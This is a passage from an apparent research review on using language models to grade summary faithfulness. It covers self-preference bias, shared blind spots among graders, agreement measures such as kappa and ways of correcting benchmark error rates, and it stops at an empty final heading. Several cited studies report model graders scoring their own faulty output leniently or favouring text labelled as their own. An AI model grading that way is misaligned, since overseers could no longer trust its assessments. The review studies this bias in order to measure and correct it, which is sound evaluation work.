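In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models summarized texts from five datasets, and each then graded the summaries written by all five models and by people. Every model rated the human summaries as more faithful, so none of them simply favoured text written by models. This is the right design for testing whether graders miss their own errors, but the models rated faithfulness in general, which doesn't distinguish a widened claim from a wrong name.

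*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), which is closer in subject, tested 22 models on spin, wording in medical abstracts that makes a treatment look better than the results warrant. Most of the models rated treatments as more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, but how strongly they reacted had little to do with how well they could detect it. The spin also persisted in the models' plain-language summaries. A model may therefore detect inflated wording and still repeat it, which counts against a tight link between writing and checking. However, the spin was already in the source, whereas the summary's writer adds scope inflation.

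A crossed experiment like the one outlined at the start could use eight models, two from each of four developers, to summarize 200 trial abstracts each, for a total of 1,600 summaries. Experts would label every limit that a summary dropped and decide whether the omission widened the claim. The graders would have to name any missing limits.

Suppose the experts found one widened claim in 30% of the summaries. The graders would have 3,840 chances to catch an error: 480 in their own summaries, 480 in those of the other model from the same developer, and 2,880 in those from other developers. Labelling the summaries would be a lot of work but feasible, since Peters and Chin-Yee's team coded about three times as many, although with a simpler scheme.

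The analysis could resemble the one by Jin and colleagues, with two further terms for the model's family and its own omissions:

log-odds of a miss = grader + writer + limit + *a* × same model + *b* × same family + *c* × own omission

- "Grader" allows for how often each grader misses errors in general.
- "Writer" allows for how hard each writer's errors are to spot.
- "Limit" allows for the difficulty of each item, such as the 26 weeks in the dulaglutide abstract.
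- "Same model" is 1 when a grader marks its own summary, and 0 otherwise.
- "Same family" is 1 when it marks a summary by the other model from its developer, and 0 otherwise.
- "Own omission" is the share of the grader's own summaries of that abstract that drop the limit. Each model should summarize each abstract several times, because a single summary may drop or keep a limit by chance.

A shared blind spot would appear mainly in *c*, because most of the data for this term come from other models' summaries. The term *a* captures any other leniency a grader shows towards its own text, and *b* captures any other leniency towards text from its family. The graders should also grade error-free summaries, to show whether they are lenient only when there are errors to miss.

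The "limit" term matters because some omissions are harder for any grader to spot. Suppose grader A misses 70% of the limits it tends to drop and 40% of the limits it tends to keep, while grader B misses 60% and 40% of the same two sets. Then 20 points of A's 30-point gap reflect the difficulty of the limits, and only the other 10 are a blind spot specific to A.

A version that takes less work could start from Chen and colleagues' data. Researchers would ask each grader to summarize the evidence passages several times, record which limits it dropped, and check whether it also tended to miss the edits that removed those limits.

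## Whether graders favour their own text

Researchers have studied self-preference, the term *a* in the analysis proposed above, far more than shared blind spots. Studies from 2024 reported it in several leading models, but they often could not rule out that a model's own text was better, or that the grader was choosing badly between texts that were hard for it to judge. Later studies with tighter controls found a much smaller effect, which varies with the model and the task. Some models underrate their own text.

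### Measuring the preference

Suppose a grader gives its own summaries 8 out of 10 on average and other models' summaries 6. The grader may be biased, but its summaries may also be better. To tell the difference, researchers need an independent measure of quality, ideally expert labels. Self-preference is the gap that remains between texts of equal quality:

self-preference = grader's score for its own text − its score for other models' text that experts rate equally good

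*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated grader. Its score is 0.8 times the expert rating, plus 0.25 if the grader wrote the text. The first row below is the paper's example, and the other two apply the same formula to texts of unequal quality.

| Expert rating: own text | Expert rating: other text | Grader's score: own text | Grader's score: other text | Raw gap |
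|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The bias is 0.25 in every row, but the raw gap ranges from almost nothing to nearly twice that.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues then estimated the bonus for nine real models, which answered 596 prompts and graded their own and one another's answers. Trained annotators also rated the answers' quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own text higher than the annotators' ratings warranted, while Llama 3 8B scored its own text lower. The bias was only about 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, so even a bias that small could change a ranking.

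The method depends on the annotators. If graders give higher scores to a style that annotators don't care about, and also write in that style, the regression will count the effect of that style as self-preference.

### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether graders favour their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then compared their own summaries with those by the other models and by people. All three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognized their own summaries. The better a version did at this, the more it favoured its own text.

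The paper defines self-preference in terms of texts that people consider equally good, but the experiment had no human ratings. Panickssery and colleagues argued that the results still showed bias because, when two models compared the same pair of summaries, each tended to favour its own, and they could not both be right. This is good evidence that at least one model judged wrongly, but it does not show which model was biased or why. Each may just have favoured a style that it also used.

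Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that graders favour their own text because they favour predictable text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, which means that the model can easily predict each successive word. On this explanation, a grader can favour its own text without recognizing it.

One study measured self-preference using human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer over another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models.

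The team could calculate perplexity for six of the eight models. Four of those six favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, and to about the same degree whether or not they had written the answers themselves. GPT-4 was not one of the six, so the study could not test the explanation on the model with the strongest bias.

### Comparing a grader's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

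A grader that answers a question wrongly may then choose its own answer over a correct one. This could be favouritism, or the grader could be unable to identify the correct answer. In the second case, it should be just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer over the correct one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these possibilities with a control:

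1. They selected questions where the grader's own answer was wrong, or worse than another model's.
2. They measured the probability that the grader would vote for its own answer over the better one.
3. They replaced the grader's answer with a wrong or inferior answer from a third model, and measured the probability again.
4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

The team applied this control to 37,448 pairs from reruns of four earlier studies. These included the study by Panickssery and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which examined writing style and post-training data as factors in self-preference.

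On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers, so almost none of its apparent self-preference was specific to its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 62%, which was 19.3 points more than for other models' wrong answers. The gap was only 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen model tested, so greater ability did not protect against the bias.

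Roytburg and colleagues report that 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared overall, though about half of the individual tests still showed a statistically significant effect. The 89.6% matches a simple average of the percentage reductions in every test except those on news summaries. Tests where the effect turned negative count as reductions of more than 100%, which raises the average. In the tests that stayed significant, between 3% and 53% of the original effect survived, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how much of any particular grader's self-preference is real.

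On the news summaries, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for those of other models. The preference that Panickssery and colleagues had reported on the same news datasets therefore disappeared under the control. However, each of these tests used only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior, so expert labels could change the result.

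The control also assumes that the two wrong answers are about equally tempting. To check this, the team repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the grader. The results were similar, though less precise.

### Equal answers and related models

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked at answers of equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 mostly open-ended requests. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Twenty other models then compared their own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The team recorded how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written the pair.

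Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the cutoff for equality, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. The baseline also averages over many other models' answers, so it can't correct for a grader's preference for one style. A grader that prefers short, plain answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own text.

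*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for caption quality and each grader's leniency, and found that all twelve models tested favoured their own image captions.

Graders may also favour text by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models, without giving any grader its own text. It first compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. This measure, by which Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased, mostly reflected the quality of each family's answers (correlation 0.95).

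The team then held the writer fixed and compared graders, checking, for example, whether Yi's answers got more support from the Yi grader than from the other three. All four families now favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

This study also gives the familiarity explanation some new support. Same-family answers were about twice as predictable to graders, per word, as other answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This is only an association, since related models may share habits of content and style that make their text both predictable and appealing to one another.

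### Telling the grader who wrote the text

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with no writing style to recognize. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. They then rated all the selections on seven-point scales.

Without labels, seven of the ten graders rated their own selections higher on average. The preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and grader severity, and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks. Chae and colleagues count this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had recognizable habits of selection. But that explanation is mainly about differences in wording, which their design removed.

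In a second experiment, the graders were told that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Every selection was tested with both labels, so half of the labels were false. Selections scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. The true source of a selection had no detectable effect on its score.

Six of the ten graders scored text higher when it was labelled "own" and lower when it was labelled "other" than when it had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised their scores for "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other". Panickssery and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their two sets of news articles, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own.

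In a follow-up with research proposals, labelling proposals as the grader's own raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, both on ten-point scales. This suggests that the label does more than make graders generous.

Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with a verifiable right answer, so the size of the effect on faithfulness checks is unknown. A model that checks its own draft within the same conversation effectively has an authorship label to react to, unlike a grader that receives only a source and an unlabelled summary.

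### Grading against yes-or-no criteria

In most of these experiments, graders judged which text was better or how good a text was overall. Checking faithfulness often involves a narrower question, such as whether the source supports a claim. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied such decisions. Its twelve graders judged whether an answer met a single criterion, such as containing no commas. On two benchmarks, a program supplied the correct verdict.

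For criteria that answers had failed, the team divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly. On code, where graders had to decide whether a program would pass a test, eight were significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's ratio was so high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures, as its verdicts were 97% accurate overall.

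Pombal and colleagues also compared items of similar difficulty, because a strong programmer's bugs may be harder to spot. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio for OpenAI's open model, GPT-oss-120B, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain more of its result than of GPT-5's.

The ratio would also count a blind spot as self-preference, for example if a model misunderstood a task both when writing the code and when grading it.

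On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the standard was the majority vote of a panel of five models. After adjustment for general severity, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the panel did, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalise a fault than for those that reward a merit, and stronger for communication than for accuracy.

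Graders favoured their own text less when scoring against criteria than when choosing between two answers. Unlike Awuni and colleagues, Pombal and colleagues found little connection between self-preference and perplexity. Predictable wording may influence graders more when they choose the better answer than when they check whether an answer meets a stated requirement.

Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own text depended on the task. It graded its own faulty code leniently, but in the comparisons by Yang and colleagues it chose its own answers less than half as often as the baseline.

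### What this means for widened claims

None of these studies measured scope inflation. Pombal and colleagues' study is the most relevant to a yes-or-no faithfulness check, because its graders applied single criteria with definite answers, though they had no source text to consult. It suggests that a model could be lenient when it checks its own summaries, especially if the criterion describes a fault, such as "the summary overgeneralizes".

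Spiliopoulou and colleagues had people and models score faithfulness on a scale, separately from other qualities. Mistral Large favoured its own text more on faithfulness than on the other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own text down especially hard. Most models showed less self-preference on news summaries than on open-ended questions, which is mildly reassuring, although the news datasets were older and the models may have trained on them.

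*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more favourably than other graders did, but Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably.

The figures from Wataoka, Yang, Awuni, Chae and their colleagues concern open-ended preference. They show that graders can have such biases, but they should not be used to estimate how often a grader will pass an unsupported claim. A small bias can decide the winner between two equally good answers, but may change nothing when a source plainly contradicts a claim. Its effect on widened claims, which the source partly supports, is probably somewhere in between.

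*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and found no overall self-preference. But only one model acted as both writer and grader, and the study had no human ratings. Length had a much clearer effect. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, and 57% after the team held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length.

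Self-preference would raise scores only for the grader's own widened claims, but a preference for confident, tidy prose would raise them for any writer's. "Dulaglutide is effective and safe" is easier to read than a sentence that includes two doses, a placebo and a 26-week limit. A grader that prefers such prose would seem to favour itself only if its own summaries were tidier or more confident than most.

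There is some evidence that graders prefer confident wording. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models graded job applicants' answers that had the same technical content but either confident or hedged wording. Llama 70B credited none of the hedged answers with clear understanding, but praised five of the confident ones for deep understanding or exceptional competence. The sample was small, and the evidence about scope is only indirect, because removing hedges inflates a claim's strength rather than its scope. A preference for length could help careful summaries, since stating limits takes words, but a writer could use those words for more findings instead.

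Removing a grader's self-preference would not help it catch errors that it also misses in other models' text. Suppose models A and B each write 100 summaries that wrongly omit the 26-week limit, and A, as the grader, passes 80 of its own and 70 of B's. Fully correcting for self-preference would reduce the 80 to 70. A would still miss 70% of the errors because it does not treat the duration as a limit on the finding, regardless of which model wrote the summary.

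The control used by Roytburg and colleagues has the same limitation. It subtracts a grader's votes for other models' errors, so an error that the grader accepts from every model cancels out. This is the right way to measure favouritism, but a grader that shows none can still be unreliable. On the news summaries, GPT-4 showed no self-preference, yet the figures imply that it voted for another model's inferior summary over a better one with a probability of roughly two-thirds.

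## What agreement with expert raters shows and hides

A grader with no preference for its own text can still miss most widened claims. Researchers usually measure a grader's reliability by how often its verdicts match expert labels. This agreement rate can be very high even when the grader misses most widened claims, because they are often a small share of the sample.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It is easy to understand, but chance alone can make it high. Two raters who each randomly label 95% of claims clean will agree on 90.5% of them.

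Cohen's kappa corrects for this, using the same form as the CAPA statistic for similar models:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if they assigned labels at random, with each rater using each label as often as before. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

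Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It takes the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item, and works out expected agreement from how common each label is overall. Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha allows for missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

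*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. Human annotators and two model graders judged 130 readouts of a coding model's goals. The human annotators accepted 122 of them. The last two rows of the table follow from the published counts.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Caught, of the eight that people did not accept | 6 | 1 |
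| PABAK | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 86% | 56% |

Percent agreement makes the graders look almost equally good, although GPT-5 accepted seven of the eight bad readouts. Kappa exposes the difference.

Some researchers distrust kappa on lopsided samples like this one, because it can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for that reason and reports other measures, including PABAK, a version of kappa that adjusts for how common each label is. With two labels, PABAK is twice the proportion of agreement, minus 1, so here it would have hidden GPT-5's failure. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) also criticizes kappa, but recommends averaging sensitivity and specificity instead, which puts GPT-5 only slightly above chance.

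### A kappa of 0.87 with a 70% miss rate

Kappa helped in that case because the grader missed nearly all the errors. It helps much less when the grader catches a common type of error and misses a rare one. Take an invented sample of 1,000 claims:

| Expert label | Claims | Flagged by the grader | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Scope-inflated | 40 | 12 | 30% |
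| Clean | 660 | 13 | 2% |

The grader correctly flags 297 claims and correctly passes 647, so it agrees with the experts on 94.4%. The experts found errors in 34% of the claims and the grader flagged 31%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.34 × 0.31 + 0.66 × 0.69, or about 0.561. Kappa is therefore (0.944 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561), or about 0.87. Most researchers would consider this kappa excellent, but the grader still misses 70% of the scope inflation.

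Kappa barely depends on how the grader handles scope. It would be 0.84 if the grader had missed all 40 widened claims and 0.94 if it had caught them all. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness. It is 93% here because the 300 fabricated claims dominate the sensitivity figure.

Excluding one type of error, fabricated claims, leaves percent agreement at 94% but lowers kappa to 0.34 and balanced accuracy to 64%.

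Researchers who report agreement separately for each criterion often find large differences. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models with a human consensus on seven criteria for how chatbots respond to users showing signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

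### A clinical study that counted scope inflation

The same problem affects a study that counted scope inflation as its own category. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four medical guidelines. The models had to back every claim with a word-for-word quote. DeepSeek V4 Flash then graded whether the quotes fully supported each claim, partially supported it, did not support it or contradicted it. If a claim went beyond its quotes, the grader also chose one of four reasons:

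- The claim added something that the quotes did not mention.
- It inflated the strength of a recommendation.
- It inflated the scope, by widening the population in the quote.
- It turned an association into a cause.

Two of the paper's authors checked 70 verdicts without seeing the grader's labels. They agreed with the grader about as well (kappas of 0.858 and 0.810) as they did with each other (0.853). Both accepted all 30 "fully supported" verdicts in the sample, and in every disagreement the grader was stricter than the human annotator.

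This is good evidence that the grader can tell full support from partial support. But the annotators checked only the support verdicts, not the reasons, so nobody validated the "scope inflation" label. The sample was also too small to validate it. The grader found 3 to 12 cases of scope inflation per model, for a total of 115 among the 7,049 claims with a usable quote. If the team chose the 30 "partially supported" claims at random, only about one was likely to be a case of scope inflation.

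Thirty correct passes are also weak evidence that the grader missed few cases. Suppose it had caught only half of the scope inflation, leaving another 115 widened claims among the 3,902 it passed. A random sample of 30 passes would include none of them about 41% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also had two other models grade all the claims. DeepSeek's verdicts had a kappa of 0.788 with GPT-5-mini's and 0.647 with Grok 4.3's, which the paper calls substantial agreement. The totals across all fourteen models show how much less stable the reasons are:

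| Grader | Fully supported | Added content | Strength inflation | Scope inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3,902 | 2,725 | 293 | 115 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,739 | 2,925 | 196 | 166 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3,051 | 3,689 | 216 | 71 |

GPT-5-mini found more than twice as much scope inflation as Grok did in the same answers. Without expert labels for the reasons, we can't tell which count is closer to the truth.

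All three may be too low by the definition used here, because the grader received the question, the claim and the quotes, but not the guideline. If a guideline recommends a drug for adults with diabetes and the writer's quote leaves out "with diabetes", the grader can rate a claim about all adults as fully supported.

### When the grader is also a contestant

DeepSeek V4 Flash was one of the fourteen models under test, so it graded its own answers. Zhang and colleagues compared its grades with those of the other two graders and found no sign of self-preference. The published figures support this. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks seventh by share of fully supported claims under both its own grading and GPT-5-mini's, and sixth under Grok's.

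This comparison gives some evidence against favouritism, but it can't rule out a blind spot that all three graders share. DeepSeek V4 Flash also decided which sentences counted as claims before grading began, and the paper acknowledges that this could have affected its own result.

### Labels that come from models

In some datasets, the labels come mostly from models. For RIGOURATE, the system that scores how far a paper's claims exceed its evidence, James and colleagues used eight open models to label 10,641 claims from 872 machine learning papers. The models chose the claims and the evidence by majority vote, then each gave every claim an overstatement score from 0 to 1. They scored the claims again after reading the papers' peer review comments. For the test data, the label is the average of all these scores.

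To check whether any single model had too much influence, the team left each one out in turn. This changed a claim's score by about 0.03 or less on average, so the labels do not depend on one outlier model.

But this check can't detect an error that the models share. If all eight consider a missing duration harmless, they all give the claim a low score, and the average stays low whichever model the team removes. The team would see the same agreement if all eight were right.

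Models share errors often enough for this to matter. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten graders provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If the correlation were the same among RIGOURATE's eight models, they would provide about as much as three. That figure is an average over all errors, and when all eight models make the same error, their votes provide no more information than a single vote would.

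The peer reviews bring in some human judgement. After reading them, the models raised 51% of their scores, lowered 33%, and agreed with one another more. Low scores mostly rose and high scores mostly fell, which James and colleagues describe as a calibration effect. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since extreme scores tend to become less extreme on any second rating. The increase in agreement is hard to interpret because the models all read the same comments.

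The comparison with two human raters is the better check, and its alpha of 0.62 shows that the scores roughly follow human judgement. However, the raters gave one mark for scope and strength together, so their ratings can't show whether the eight models overlook either. The team also chose claims from across the full range of scores, and agreement is usually higher when a sample includes many clear cases at both ends.

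These limits also apply to any grader that learns from the labels. Fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's concordance with RIGOURATE's scores from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 means the two sets of scores match perfectly. If the eight models share a blind spot, the fine-tuned model has learned it too.

### Labels that a grader can match without reading for meaning

Human labels can also be a poor test. Chen and colleagues examined public datasets that researchers use to check graders. Most contain pairs of answers with the better one labelled. The team trained simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words, and measured how often the predictors picked the answer labelled as better.

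| Dataset | Labels matched from surface features alone |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The paper's abstract says this range, 55 to 67%, covers five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time, so it has no pairs to compare.

RewardBench tried to prevent graders from succeeding by simply choosing the longer answer. As a result, always picking the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench did best, probably because it presents every pair in three different styles.

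Chen and colleagues expected surface features to predict human votes less well than they predict labels based on how each answer was produced. The MT-Bench result went against that expectation, but it does not prove that the MT-Bench labels are wrong. Either the theory is incomplete or people's votes largely reflect a preference about length, and the team could not tell which. In either case, a grader that matches 70% of the MT-Bench votes does little better than a predictor that uses only surface features.

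None of the four sets has labels for scope. The most relevant result comes from a fifth set of pairs, which some of the same researchers built to train models to match their claims to the evidence. The surface predictors picked the preferred answer in 99.6% of its pairs, largely because those answers fell within a narrow range of lengths. A grader could therefore score nearly perfectly on that set without comparing a claim with its evidence.

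Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting *validation power*, which is people's agreement with the labels minus the best surface predictor's agreement with them. If the difference is close to zero, a grader's agreement with the labels is almost no evidence of how well it judges. The team also designed a replacement for its own dataset, in which three people would label single sentences without knowing where the sentences came from, but it has not yet collected the labels.

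### When experts disagree about overreach

The task limits how closely a grader can be expected to match experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.25 between one pair of experts judging whether replies validated a person's emotions, and 0.58 between another pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher kappa, 0.63, against the experts' median rating, possibly in part because a median smooths out individual quirks.

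Experts agree much more about overreach when the edits are small. The three annotators who checked Chen and colleagues' edits (kappa 0.776) all gave different answers on only two of the 478 pairs. They agreed less on edits that described something more fully. In one batch of 46 lengthened sentences, one annotator thought that 32 of the edits changed how much the sentence claimed, while the other two almost never thought so.

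Calling a drug "dulaglutide, a weekly injection" might only identify it, or it might imply that the result depends on the weekly dose. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and the instructions did not cover this case. Whole reports are even harder to judge. The two people who checked SmoothScore by hand often disagreed about which claims were materially smoothed.

A majority vote hides disagreement among experts. If two of three experts accept a claim, it is labelled "clean", and a grader that agrees with the third expert is marked wrong. Researchers could avoid this by scoring contested claims separately, or by agreeing on the labelling rules before anyone starts. For scope, the instructions should at least specify whether changing from past to present tense widens a claim, and whether a limit stated earlier in the summary still applies.

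### When can a model replace a human rater?

Since experts don't always agree, a fairer standard for a grader may be whether it does as well as another expert would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. It needs at least three human annotators and roughly 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare how well the model and the missing annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
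3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's figure is higher than the annotator's minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The paper suggests 0.2 when the annotators are experts.
5. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

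On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with some form of prompting. The models are now old, but the test has a weakness that matters for any grader of faithfulness. In one dataset, SummEval, experts rated summaries on several qualities, including consistency with the source, and 89% of the majority ratings for consistency were 5, the top score. The small model Mistral 7B passed on consistency, apparently because it also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass.

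They solve this by giving rare labels more weight. Suppose 4 of 100 summaries contain scope inflation, the experts always agree, and a useless grader calls every summary clean. The grader does as well as an expert on 96% of the summaries, and the expert's figure is 100%. The gap of 0.04 is within the allowance of 0.2, so the grader passes. With the weighting, the clean and inflated summaries each count for half, so the grader's figure drops to 50%, the gap grows to 0.5, and the grader fails.

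The weighting can't add evidence, though. By the paper's formula, those 100 weighted summaries carry about as much information as 15 unweighted ones. The weighting also works only if the experts label scope inflation separately. If they use one label for every kind of unfaithful summary, a grader that catches the fabrications can pass even if it misses scope inflation.

Because specialists are expensive, the paper also includes a version of the test for studies with a single expert. It tests whether the model matches the expert better than non-experts do. A model could pass this test and still miss most of what the expert finds.

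*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops an earlier test's requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, models passed 71 times with a standard prompt and 95 times with the best of five prompts. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

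Both tests measure whether a model can replace a typical annotator. If the annotators overlook dropped age limits, a grader that also overlooks them will still match their ratings.

### Measuring sensitivity to scope inflation

A sound validation reports the grader's sensitivity to each type of error and its specificity on clean claims. Each figure also needs an interval, because sensitivity is estimated only from the claims that contain the error, which may be few. The hypothetical grader caught 12 of 40 widened claims, or 30%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The table shows how the 95% interval narrows as the number of widened claims grows, assuming the grader still catches 30% of them.

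| Widened claims in the sample | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11–60% |
| 40 | 12 | 18–45% |
| 100 | 30 | 22–40% |
| 200 | 60 | 24–37% |

*Averaging Bias* is a partial model for this. One annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries, and the paper gives each grader's error rate on each benchmark with a 95% interval. Where its analysis depends on a maximum error rate, the paper also calculates that maximum, so readers can see whether the grader is accurate enough for that analysis. But the error rate combines all types of error, so a low rate could still hide poor results on scope.

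The main difficulty is finding enough widened claims. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found with their grader, experts would have to label about 12,000 randomly chosen claims to find 200 widened ones. Planting the errors, as Chen and colleagues did, takes much less work and makes it easy to include harmless edits as a control. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those models make when they summarize.

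For natural errors, researchers could start with the claims that several different graders flag. In the clinical study, the three graders together labelled at most 352 claims as scope inflation, so experts could check them all. The experts would also need to label a random sample of the remaining 6,700 or so claims to look for widened claims that all three graders missed. This sample has to be large, because even if experts checked 300 claims and found no scope inflation, up to about 1% of the remainder, or 67 claims, could still be widened.

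## How missed errors distort benchmark scores and rankings

Once experts have measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can calculate how far a benchmark's reported error rate is from the true one. If the grader misses the same share of every writer's errors, the benchmark usually still ranks the writers correctly. But if the miss rate varies by writer, a worse writer can rank above a better one, and running the grader on more claims will not correct the ranking.

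### From the true rate to the reported one

Suppose a writer inflates the scope of a share *p* of its claims. The grader flags some of these and also, by mistake, some clean claims. The total share it flags, *q*, is the error rate that the benchmark reports:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The grader in the first worked example had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. When 30% of summaries contain scope inflation, it correctly flags 12% of all summaries and wrongly flags 7%, so the benchmark reports a rate of 19%. For a careful writer with a true rate of 5%, it would report 11.5%. The grader therefore understates high error rates and overstates low ones. Its misses and false flags cancel out when the true rate is about 14%.

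Solving the formula for *p* gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is 0.09 / 0.30, which recovers the true 30%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags inflated and clean claims at the same rate. When it is 0, *q* contains no information about *p*.

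If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for two writers, the reported gap between them is the true gap multiplied by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The writers stay in the correct order as long as J is above 0, but the gap shrinks. With this grader, writers with true rates of 30% and 20% would appear to have rates of 19% and 16%. A perfect grader would need about 290 claims from each writer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This grader would need about 2,500, which is tolerable because automated verdicts cost little.

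### A ranking in the wrong order

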